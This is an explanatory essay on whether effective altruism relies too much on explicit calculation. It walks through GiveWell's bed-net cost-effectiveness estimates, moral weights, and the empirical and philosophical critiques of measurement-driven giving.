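# Calculation, Intuition, Moral Rules and Tradition as Guides to Action, and the Charge That Effective Altruism Relies Too Much on Numbers

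## Four guides to action and what the dispute is about

Explicit calculation, intuition, moral rules and tradition are four guides people use to decide what to do, including how to do good. A person who calculates writes down the options, estimates their results in numbers and compares the totals. A person who goes by intuition accepts what seems true or right without working through steps. Moral rules require or forbid certain kinds of acts, such as lying. Traditions are practices and beliefs that people follow largely because they inherited them.

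Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight each guide deserves. The sharpest recent case is the dispute over effective altruism, a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. Critics charge that effective altruists put too much trust in numbers or, as some put it, in "reason and empiricism". The phrase here means reasoning from evidence, as effective altruists do when they collect data and argue from it. It doesn't refer to the early modern dispute between rationalists such as Descartes, who thought the mind could reach important truths without experience, and empiricists such as Locke, who traced knowledge back to the senses.

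### One gift of 5,000 dollars

Suppose a donor has $5,000 to give and is considering a charity that hands out mosquito nets, the hospice that cared for the donor's father, and the family's church.

A donor who calculates will look for a cost-effectiveness estimate, which measures how much good a programme does per unit of money. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities, publishes such estimates. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a net costs about 6 dollars to provide, and the money GiveWell directed to nets through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved a life for roughly every 5,500 dollars. For vitamin A supplements for young children, the figure was about 3,500 dollars per life. At those rates, the gift would pay for about 830 nets and prevent 0.9 deaths, or 1.4 deaths if spent on vitamin A.

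The figure of nine-tenths of a death is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, says in its *Core EA principles* that a 10 per cent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 lives for sure, because it saves 10 lives in expectation. GiveWell's researchers rate the evidence for vitamin A slightly below the evidence for nets because the studies disagree more, so the donor with 5,000 dollars still has to decide how far to believe the 1.4. There are probably no estimates at all for the hospice and the church.

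"Intuition" can mean a hunch or a moral intuition. A hunch is a quick judgement about a matter of fact, made without steps the person can state. For example, the donor has met the hospice's director and feels sure the place is well run. A moral intuition is a judgement about right or wrong that seems true without being inferred from an argument. The donor may feel it is fitting to repay the people who cared for a dying parent.

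The best-known argument for sending the money abroad also begins with a moral intuition. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argued that the same principle obliges people to help strangers far away. In *Getting Good*, a magazine essay about the movement, Levov (2026) recalls hearing the story as a young farm worker and immediately objecting, "who is this fictitious kid?" Levov could see no connection with a person halfway across the world. A donor who trusts intuition therefore still has to choose between the intuition about the pond and the one about distance.

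Now suppose the donor promised the 5,000 dollars to the hospice last year. Many people would say that the promise settles the matter. They are following a deontic rule, which requires or forbids a kind of act, and they don't reconsider it in each case by checking what else the money could buy. A related idea is the side constraint, a limit on what someone may do to others even when crossing it would bring better results. For example, the donor may not steal another 5,000 dollars from an employer, however many nets it would buy.

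A donor who follows tradition might give the money to the church because their parents and grandparents gave a tenth of their income there, without having compared the church with anything else. The practice may have lasted because it does some good that nobody has written down, or it may have lasted for some other reason.

In practice people mix these guides. A donor who copies GiveWell's list without checking it is trusting other people's calculations rather than doing any. Effective altruism's standard pledge is to give at least 10 per cent of one's income, the same share as the religious tithe.

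### What effective altruism is

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later defined it in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as both an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. The practical project is to use the findings to try to improve the world.

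This definition describes something people can take up, and makes no claim about whether they have a duty to do so or how much they must give. Its idea of the good is "tentatively" impartial and welfarist, which means that effective altruists assume, until shown otherwise, that doing good means promoting wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. The definition also allows many kinds of evidence. MacAskill calls it naïve to rely only on randomised controlled trials, which assign people by lot to receive a programme or not. No trial can give the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so for such questions effective altruists use theoretical models, surveys, simple fact-finding and argument. Critics who attack the movement for believing only in trials are therefore attacking a view that its leading theorist rejects, although this doesn't settle what the movement's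 funders do in practice.

The Centre for Effective Altruism sorts its principles by how confident it is in them. The core ones are scope sensitivity (helping many lives matters more than helping few), impartiality, a "scout mindset" of looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas, and the recognition of tradeoffs. Expected value appears only on a second list, of principles in which the Centre is somewhat less confident, with a warning that it is hard to apply when the exact probabilities aren't given. That list also includes using rough calculations to compare options, caring mainly about outcomes, and being open to unusual ideas. The Centre comes closest to a view of tradition when it justifies this openness on the grounds that society's consensus has often been wrong, as it was about slavery.

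The movement has no membership list, so its size is easiest to judge from money and events. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* counts 11,153 people from 118 countries who have promised a tenth of their income. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed more than 1 billion dollars in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). GiveWell committed 418 million dollars that year and another 400 million in the first half of 2026. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it expected to approach or pass 1 billion by December. These totals overlap because Coefficient Giving funds part of GiveWell's grants. The largest conference, in London in May 2026, drew over 2,000 people, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*. The press kit also puts global health and development at more than 60 per cent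 of the movement's grant money from 2012 to 2023.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 badly damaged effective altruism, because FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, had been one of the movement's best-known supporters. The news agency AFP reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), carried by eNCA, that the movement was growing again, had no leader or spokesperson, and was under fresh attack from the Trump administration.

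### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Much of the dispute about calculation depends on the difference between a standard of rightness and a decision procedure. A standard of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose what to do.

Saving for retirement shows how a standard for judging choices can differ from a method for making them. The best fund to buy is the one that will have grown most by the time the saver retires. That standard is hard to fault, but savers can't use it to pick a fund because nobody knows in advance which one will grow most. Many savers do better with a simple rule, such as buying a cheap index fund and leaving it alone. They follow the rule because it helps them do well by the standard, even though they never apply the standard directly.

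The main moral theories are primarily views about standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. Utilitarians measure consequences by total welfare, and they count a benefit to one person the same as an equal benefit to anyone else. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, are wrong because of the kind of act they are, and can still be wrong even when they would bring better results.

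Critics of utilitarianism objected that it requires people to go through life calculating, which is impossible in practice, so the theory must be false. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions, and that difficulties with the procedure do not show that the account is false. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, described a "sophisticated consequentialist" who applies this distinction. This person is committed to living in the way that has the best results but is not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist, and may visit a sick friend out of affection.

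There are good utilitarian reasons not to calculate. Working out the options takes time, and a 50-dollar gift doesn't justify a week spent comparing charities. People also tend to make mistakes in their own favour. Someone who reconsiders honesty whenever a lie looks useful will probably lie too often. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should tell people to decide mainly by rules. The two-level view extends this idea to moral life as a whole. It holds that good results are the standard, but that people should usually decide by rules and trained dispositions.

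Bales's reply defends a theory, but effective altruism is a practice. GiveWell's staff compare programmes by estimated lives saved per dollar, and they direct hundreds of millions of dollars partly on that basis. If explicit calculation works badly as a decision procedure, they have a serious problem even if utilitarianism is true.

Effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism either, since a person can want to help others as much as possible without thinking that nothing else matters. Still, in a 2017 survey of effective altruists that MacAskill cites, 52.8 per cent said they leaned towards utilitarianism and 3.9 per cent towards deontology, while a quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. Anyone could answer the survey, so the figures are only suggestive.

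### Two forms of the critique

The charge that effective altruists rely too much on numbers can mean two things.

The charge can be a claim about results, which this report will refer to as the results objection. On this reading, people who follow experienced hunches, firm rules or old practices do more good than people who calculate, even by the calculators' own standard of saving lives and reducing suffering. On this view, calculators do worse because they favour whatever is easy to measure, put wrong numbers into their estimates, or talk themselves into schemes that a simple rule would have ruled out.

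The charge can also be a claim about values. According to this values objection, a calculation might be perfectly accurate and still leave out things that matter in themselves, such as a promise already made or a special duty to one's own child.

Critics often press both objections together, and the replies then fail to address the one they are meant to answer. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) keeps them apart. It considers the worry about measurability bias, which means favouring an option because its results are easy to measure, not because they are better. This is a results objection, and Chappell replies that if the bias does harm, anyone trying to do the most good has a reason to correct it. The reply shows that the aim is sound, but not that effective altruists succeed in correcting the bias. Chappell separately discusses the view that Americans should protect their compatriots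 from racism before they protect Nigerians from malaria, even if the malaria work would do more for people's wellbeing. Better estimates would not answer someone who holds this view, because that person already accepts what the estimates would show.

The promise to the hospice shows the difference. Suppose a defender of promises argues from results: people who break their word for a better cause destroy trust, deceive themselves about how good the cause is, and end up doing less good than people who keep their promises. This is an empirical claim, so we can imagine testing it. Researchers follow a thousand donors who made such promises, half of whom kept them and half of whom spent the money on nets instead. The researchers count everything, including lives saved, hospice services cut, hurt feelings, and later gifts lost because nobody trusted the donors any more. If the promise-breakers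 turned out to have done far more good, and the finding held up when others repeated the study, the results objection would be refuted, at least for promises of this kind.

A second defender of promises never mentioned results, and thinks the donor owes the hospice the money because the donor promised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a classic utilitarian thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on people, not because a promise was made. The second defender thinks the promise counts in its own right, so this person could accept every figure in the study and still be persuaded only by a moral argument.

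The reverse finding would be just as one-sided. If the promise-keepers had done more good, a utilitarian could adopt strict promise-keeping as a decision procedure and remain a utilitarian. The second defender would then agree with the utilitarian about what to do, but would have no new support for the view that promises matter in themselves.

Evidence bears on the values objection in one indirect way, by helping us estimate what would be lost by acting on it. If GiveWell's estimates are roughly right, keeping the promise means saving about 0.9 fewer lives in expectation. Someone may believe that promises matter in themselves and still think that loss is too great to justify keeping this one.

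Effective altruists already accept part of the values objection. MacAskill and Pummer, in *Effective altruism*, define the project as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints", so a donor who will not steal to buy nets, or who thinks a promise to a hospice is binding, can still be an effective altruist. Partiality, which means giving more weight to the interests of people with whom one has a special relationship, is harder to reconcile with the project. MacAskill's definition explicitly excludes views on which the wellbeing of one's compatriots counts for more than that of foreigners. The Centre for Effective Altruism asks for impartiality only with the resources a person has chosen to devote to altruism, so parents can spend the rest of their money on their own children. But the 5,000 dollars in the example is money for doing good. If a donor who has made no promise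 gives it to the hospice simply because the people there looked after their father, the gift falls outside the definition.

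## How effective altruists turn evidence into numbers, and their case for doing so

GiveWell's estimates for mosquito nets are an unusually detailed example of explicit calculation, and large sums depend on them. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work.

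### From a grant to deaths averted

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant to deliver insecticide-treated nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where malaria is especially common. GiveWell (2026) has published each main step of the estimate behind the grant.

GiveWell starts with the cost of reaching one child under five, which it estimates at 24 dollars. At that price the grant reaches about 400,000 young children. The 24 dollars covers both buying and delivering the nets, but this grant pays only for delivery, so the 400,000 is only the grant's share of the children reached. GiveWell estimates that 24 per cent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 300,000 extra children protected. Nets wear out, and GiveWell expects those in Ituri to protect a child for about a year and a half.

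The next input is how many young children malaria would kill if they had no nets. GiveWell's figure for Ituri is 1.1 per cent a year. Records of causes of death are unreliable where malaria is worst, so GiveWell relies on statistical models such as the Global Burden of Disease, a large international effort to estimate deaths and illness. For the whole country, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) attributes 35.5 per cent of deaths under five directly to malaria. For each of these, it adds 0.569 deaths to which malaria contributes indirectly, which brings the total to 56 per cent. As a check, GiveWell cites researchers in Sierra Leone who took tissue samples from 294 children who had died and found that malaria had played a part in 42.9 per cent of the deaths.

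GiveWell estimates the effect of the nets mainly from a review of 23 randomised trials by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. According to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), the pooled trials suggest that handing out nets reduces malaria cases by 45 per cent. GiveWell applies this result to deaths, adjusting it up because sleeping under a net protects a child more than merely living where nets are handed out, and down because mosquitoes have become more resistant to insecticide since the trials. Its final estimate for Ituri is a 50 per cent reduction in malaria deaths.

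Multiplying these inputs gives the number of young children's deaths the grant averts:

deaths averted = (grant ÷ cost per child reached) × share who would otherwise have no net × years of protection × yearly malaria death rate × reduction in deaths

= (9,600,000 ÷ 24) × 0.76 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.50 ≈ 2,500

Dividing the grant by 2,500 deaths gives about 3,800 dollars per death averted.

### From deaths to a multiple of cash

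GiveWell also uses moral weights to compare averted deaths with other benefits, such as higher incomes. These weights are numbers for how much good each kind of outcome does. One unit is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. In its estimates for nets, including *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*, GiveWell has counted averting a young child's death as 116 units. At $3,800 per death averted, nets therefore produce about 0.03 units per dollar.

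GiveWell then divides by a benchmark, which GiveWell (2026) defines as the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on 2.15 dollars a day, counting only the recipient's extra consumption. That comes to about 0.003 units per dollar, or about one unit for every 330 dollars. On these rounded numbers, averting children's deaths with nets does about ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. GiveWell's published figure is 9 times, and rounding can account for the difference.

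Young children's deaths make up only 63 per cent of the benefits in the Ituri estimate. Another 17 per cent comes from deaths averted among older people, and 21 per cent from the higher incomes that children may earn as adults if they avoid malaria. The evidence for the income effect is much weaker than the evidence on malaria cases. It comes from two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria, and in 2023 GiveWell cut the studies' combined estimate by 70 per cent because it doubted their quality. Even after this, income made up 25 to 40 per cent of the modelled benefits of nets, depending on the country, and GiveWell said it was nervous about giving such speculative evidence so much weight.

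Counting all three kinds of benefit raises the result from 9 to about 14 times the benchmark. GiveWell then adds 53 per cent for benefits and harms it hasn't modelled in detail, takes off 25 per cent for risks connected with the grantee, and makes two small deductions for the grant's effect on other funders:

9 ÷ 0.63 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

The last factor, a deduction of 4 per cent, reflects the chance that someone else would have paid for the nets, in which case GiveWell's money would change much less. In its 2023 estimate for Uganda, GiveWell deducted 32 per cent for this reason. For Ituri it had planned to deduct about 15 per cent, but then the United States cut its foreign aid and the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, had to shrink its budget. GiveWell now saw only a 5 per cent chance that anyone else would pay, so the same nets became a better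 use of its money.

The final result is 16 times the benchmark, or 3,700 dollars per life saved. GiveWell used to base its benchmark on the main programme of GiveDirectly, which gives money to poor households with no conditions attached. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), GiveWell staff concluded that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as they had thought, but the benchmark stayed at roughly its old level. On current figures, the Ituri nets therefore do four to five times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's transfers, rather than 16 times as much.

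### How far one input moves the answer

GiveWell's staff give a range for each uncertain input. They think there is a one in four chance that the true value is below the range and a one in four chance that it is above. The table shows how the final result changes when one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Result, in multiples of the benchmark |
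|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child reached | 24 dollars | 18 to 30 dollars | 21 to 13 |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 |
| Yearly malaria death rate under five | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 |

The estimate depends most on the malaria death rate. If that rate is 0.44 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent, the cost of averting a young child's death rises from about 3,800 to 9,600 dollars, and the result falls from 16 to 6 times the benchmark. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered only programmes it estimated at 8 times the benchmark or more. Its staff estimated at least a one in four chance that the death rate alone would put the grant below that line. The estimate depends much less on the effect of the nets, which many trials have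 measured.

The death rate also explains most of the difference between places. In Ondo, Nigeria, GiveWell puts it at 0.67 per cent, and averting a young child's death costs about 6,300 dollars.

GiveWell's latest big decision on nets followed the same method. In May 2026 it approved $276 million for nets across the DRC, its largest grant so far, of which Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million. The money will buy up to 92 million nets. GiveWell expects the grant to give people about 46 million nets they would not otherwise have had and to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Its best guess of the grant's cost-effectiveness is again 16 times the benchmark, with a range from 5.4 to 20.8. By then GiveWell had lowered its minimum to 6 times the benchmark.

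Before approving the grant, staff tested part of the chain against what had happened in DRC. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how they compared households on either side of provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets. The net campaigns had reduced malaria infections and child deaths. This check is valuable because it doesn't assume that old trials in other countries apply to DRC. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

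GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and says people should not take them literally. It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme meets its minimum standard. When two programmes have similar numbers, it gives more weight to other things, such as the charity's track record.

### Where the moral weights come from

Moral weights can determine which option ranks first even when nobody disputes the facts. In GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, staff estimate very roughly that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. If doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as one unit, GiveWell (2025) assigns 30 units to averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot and 127 to averting the death of a child aged one to four. The three options are then worth about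 15, 240 and 254 units. Someone who kept the clubfoot weight but assigned only 10 units to averting a child's death would rank clubfoot first.

GiveWell's weights began as the opinions of its staff. In early 2019 they were 48 units for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people in poverty for their own views. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports a survey of 1,820 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued saving lives more highly than the staff had, and they favoured young children over adults, whereas the staff had favoured adults. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they would weigh deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the weights by age. The weights now rise from 84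 for a newborn to 134 for a child of five to nine, then fall to 12 for people over 80.

These changes affect which programmes GiveWell funds. If GiveWell still valued a young child's life at 48, averting children's deaths in Ituri would count for less than 4 times the benchmark instead of 9. GiveWell acknowledges that its weights are one reason it has funded health programmes more than programmes to raise incomes.

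IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on new surveys, run in 2025, that tried several ways to make the answers more realistic. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of extra cash recipients would make them choose a cash programme over one that saved one more child. Many gave what IDinsight describes as deontological reasons. A weight of 116 implies that doubling the incomes of 117 people for a year does more good than saving one child. No finite weight can represent the view of someone who rejects every such exchange, so GiveWell overrides these respondents' view, although it consults them.

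GiveWell says it remains unsatisfied with its weights and that they come from a series of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. It also publishes a tool that lets donors enter their own. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) describes a rival approach that measures every outcome in wellbeing-adjusted life years, which usually means points on a life satisfaction scale multiplied by the years they last. This would put depression, poverty and illness on one scale based on how people feel about their lives, but it still requires a judgement about how much wellbeing a death takes away.

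Any donor who funds one programme and turns down another makes this kind of trade-off, whether or not they write it down. Writing it down lets other people see and dispute the number.

### Options without trials

To compare problems that no trial can settle, such as preventing pandemics, effective altruists often use three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defines the factors so that they multiply together and the units cancel:

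good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose one disease kills 10,000 people a year and receives 10 million dollars, while another kills 100,000 people and receives 1 billion. Suppose also that for either disease, 10 per cent more money would prevent 1 per cent of the deaths. An extra million dollars is a 10 per cent increase for the smaller disease, so it prevents 100 deaths. For the larger disease it is an increase of only 0.1 per cent, so it prevents 10. The extra million is better spent on the smaller disease, even though the larger one kills ten times as many people.

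Tractability is the weak point, because the figure in this example is an assumption, and for a new kind of problem a researcher may have little else to use. The method also assumes that each extra dollar achieves less as a field receives more money. That is often true, but a project that needs 50 million dollars to get started may achieve nothing with the first 10 million. If nobody spends anything on a problem yet, calculating the neglectedness factor means dividing by zero. The three factors work best for finding problems worth studying, before anyone estimates what a particular grant would do.

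Some funders go further and accept that most of their grants will fail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out this approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) while running Open Philanthropy. He compared it with venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many losses, and said that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail. His examples of past successes included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive pill.

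This uses the same expected value calculation as before. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of 1 million dollars each, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of saving 10,000 lives. The funder can expect one success, at a cost of 2,000 dollars per life, which is better value than the nets in Ituri. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected cost is 10,000 dollars per life and the nets are much better value. The funder will find it hard to learn which is true, because even at 1 in 20 there is a 36 per cent chance that all 20 grants fail. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) acknowledges that hits-based estimates rest on judgement calls about how often policy grants succeed. These estimates have far less evidence behind them than estimates of a net's effect.

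### Why effective altruists think the numbers are worth the trouble

The main argument is that programmes differ enormously in how much good they do. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord compared published estimates for 108 health programmes in poor countries. The best produced about 15,000 times as much health per dollar as the worst, and about 60 times as much as the median. If that is even roughly right, a donor does far more good by choosing well than by giving twice as much. Some of the spread must come from errors in the estimates, because programmes whose estimates happen to be too high are more likely to rank near the top.

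Most people seem to think that charities differ little in effectiveness. Caviola, Schubert, Teperman and colleagues (2020), in *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness*, asked people to compare the most effective charities that help the global poor with average ones. Lay people typically said the best were 1.5 times as effective, while experts typically said 100 times. When participants learned of the large difference, they gave more to the most effective charity and less to the average one, which suggests that people give to less effective charities partly because they underestimate the difference.

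The expert figure is a judgement. If nets in the DRC are among the best options and do 100 times as much good as the average charity, then GiveDirectly's cash transfers do about 20 times as much good as that average, which would require ordinary aid to be very bad. But even if the experts' answer is several times too high, the lay answer could still be far too low.

A second argument is that people's feelings respond poorly to quantity, which psychologists call scope neglect. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson, Dunford and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay for covers over waste-oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times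 as many birds.

Critics of the study point out that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, as "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent". Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three as minor. Many later surveys of this kind found that people did offer more for larger benefits, though often not in proportion. Someone who chooses between programmes by how strongly each one moves them will therefore probably give too little weight to the number of lives at stake. Counting the lives corrects this, but it does not correct measurability bias, and it does not help if the counts are wrong.

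Effective altruists have often cited a third finding, the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described in statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa gave $1.17. When the researchers first taught people about the effect, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36 and gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced giving.

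These results were useful to effective altruists because they suggested that feelings favour one child over millions. They were also awkward, because they suggested that getting people to think about numbers makes them less generous without improving how they give.

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments with a much larger sample and a plan registered in advance. They found no identifiable-victim effect and no sign that teaching people about it changed what they gave. Their reanalysis of earlier research suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. An important weakness of the replication is that participants only said what they would give, whereas people in the original study gave real money.

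In *The Identifiable Victim Effect in Charitable Giving*, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) tested the effect with real donations. They sent appeals to more than 25,000 past donors to a charity, and the letter about a single victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about statistical victims. A named child may still draw larger gifts in some settings, but the evidence no longer supports a strong general effect, or the fear that thinking about numbers makes people stingy. Maier and colleagues suggest that their results are better understood as scope neglect, since people offered about the same amount whether they read about one girl or millions of people.

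## The objection that numbers leave out what cannot be measured

Numbers help people compare programmes only when the effects can be measured. Researchers can check how many children slept under a bed net, but they can't easily put a figure on fairer trade rules or on a village's pride in a water system it built itself. Critics of effective altruism draw four conclusions from this. They say that people who rely on calculation pick the wrong programmes, trust trial results in places where those results don't hold, and force justice and dignity onto a scale where these don't belong. They also say that using a simple metric gradually changes what people care about. Better measurement could address some of these charges, but others are reasons to rely on it less.

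### Why countable programmes win

Measurability bias does harm when the best programmes are not the easiest to measure, and Gabriel (2017), in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, gives reasons to think this is often the case. Randomised trials suit programmes that researchers can test on hundreds or thousands of people or villages, but not a project that takes decades to pay off or a national campaign, which has only one nation to run in. When Gabriel was writing, all but one of the top charities of GiveWell and Giving What We Can treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with many trials. Meanwhile, he notes, trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries an estimated 100 billion dollars a year.

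Suppose a 10-million-dollar campaign had a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing those trade barriers for a single year. The expected gain to poor people would be 100 million dollars, or ten dollars for every dollar spent. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected gain would be ten cents per dollar. A funder cannot learn from a trial which figure is closer, so a funder who insists on trials will never seriously consider the campaign.

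Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) finds a similar pattern among animal charities. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates such charities on effective altruist principles, gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of the eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluators explained that they could assess the short-term effects of such reforms more confidently than the long-term effects of trying to change the system.

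A metric can also leave out part of what a programme does. Gabriel imagines a donor choosing between two national plans against AIDS. One spends everything on condoms, and the other sets aside 10 per cent for drugs for people who already have the virus. Condoms prevent more harm per dollar, so the first plan saves more lives. Yet most affected governments and populations have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated. Gabriel thinks this is because people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill. The disability-adjusted life year, which combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, does not count that hope.

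In another of his examples, a donor can pay contractors to build a village water system or help the villagers build their own. The contractors' system works better on the day it opens, but the one the villagers build may last longer, because they value it more and have learned how to build such systems. An evaluator who measures only on opening day will choose the contractors.

Halstead, Schubert, Millum and colleagues (2017) replied in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence* that Gabriel had described effective altruism too narrowly, though they conceded that some of his criticisms needed much more study. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them added that if the life-year metric wrongly leaves out hope, it is a bad measure of welfare, and a consequentialist can say so too. This seems right about both of Gabriel's examples, because an evaluator can ask people how they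 feel about the AIDS plans and go back in ten years to see whose pumps still work.

Political effects are harder to measure. Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, warned that trials miss how charities affect the institutions around them. Suppose a charity opens a good clinic near a poor government one. The families most able to complain switch to the charity's clinic, the health ministry comes under less pressure, and the government clinic gets worse for those who still depend on it. In a trial comparing the two groups of patients, this decline would make the charity look more effective.

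McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, dismisses most of the objections philosophers raise but takes this one seriously. McMahan draws on Clough and the economist Angus Deaton, and accepts that aid may keep popular discontent low enough for dictators to manage and may free their own money for weapons. But McMahan thinks it is unreasonable to demand that everyone work on institutions, just as it would be unreasonable to condemn a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not trying to end it. The comparison supports dividing the work between people who give aid and people who reform institutions, but it doesn't justify running a clinic that makes the government's clinic worse.

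Chappell extends the reply about measurability bias to political change. A critic has reason to prefer political work only if their total evidence favours it, and in that case effective altruist principles already support it. Someone who thinks civil rights activism greatly improved society, for example, can cite that as evidence for similar activism now.

*The Lessons of Effective Altruism* (Rubenstein, 2016) argues that effective altruism should be judged by its consequences as well as its principles, because it judges everything else by consequences. If its methods regularly steer money away from advocacy, it can't excuse this as unintended. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a 2023 collection of essays against effective altruism, gives one reason why such an error might persist. A calculation compares only the options somebody has listed, and radical movements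 have put more work than effective altruists into imagining how society could be organised differently.

Still, effective altruists do fund work that they can't test in trials, such as campaigns against factory farming and projects supported by hits-based grants. Gabriel reports that Open Philanthropy concluded that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective, based on natural experiments, in which events rather than researchers divide people into groups to compare. It is also far from clear that political work does more good than health programmes. Rubenstein mentions an American law that requires companies to show that minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo don't come from the conflict there. Activists in both countries said that the law did little to reduce the fighting and made life much worse for miners.

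Most of this calls for better measurement, using history and long follow-ups as well as trials, but one of Gabriel's arguments does not. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners kept going when their chances looked poor, and so built up expertise, won people's trust and were ready when opportunities came. Effective altruists try to stay willing to switch causes whenever the evidence changes. If such movements succeed because they persist, a funder who recalculates every year may give up too early, even if each estimate is reasonable, and would do better to calculate less often.

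### What a trial shows about other places

Where good trials exist, there is still the problem of applying them somewhere else. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, set out what a trial measures. Each person's outcome depends on the treatment's effect on that person and on many other causes. Subtracting the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's therefore gives:

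difference between groups = average effect on the people treated + difference in other causes between the groups

Random assignment makes the last term average out to zero over endless repetitions of the trial. In any single trial, chance may still put healthier people in one group, but this matters less as the trial gets larger. The result is also an average for the people in that trial, who are often just the people researchers could reach.

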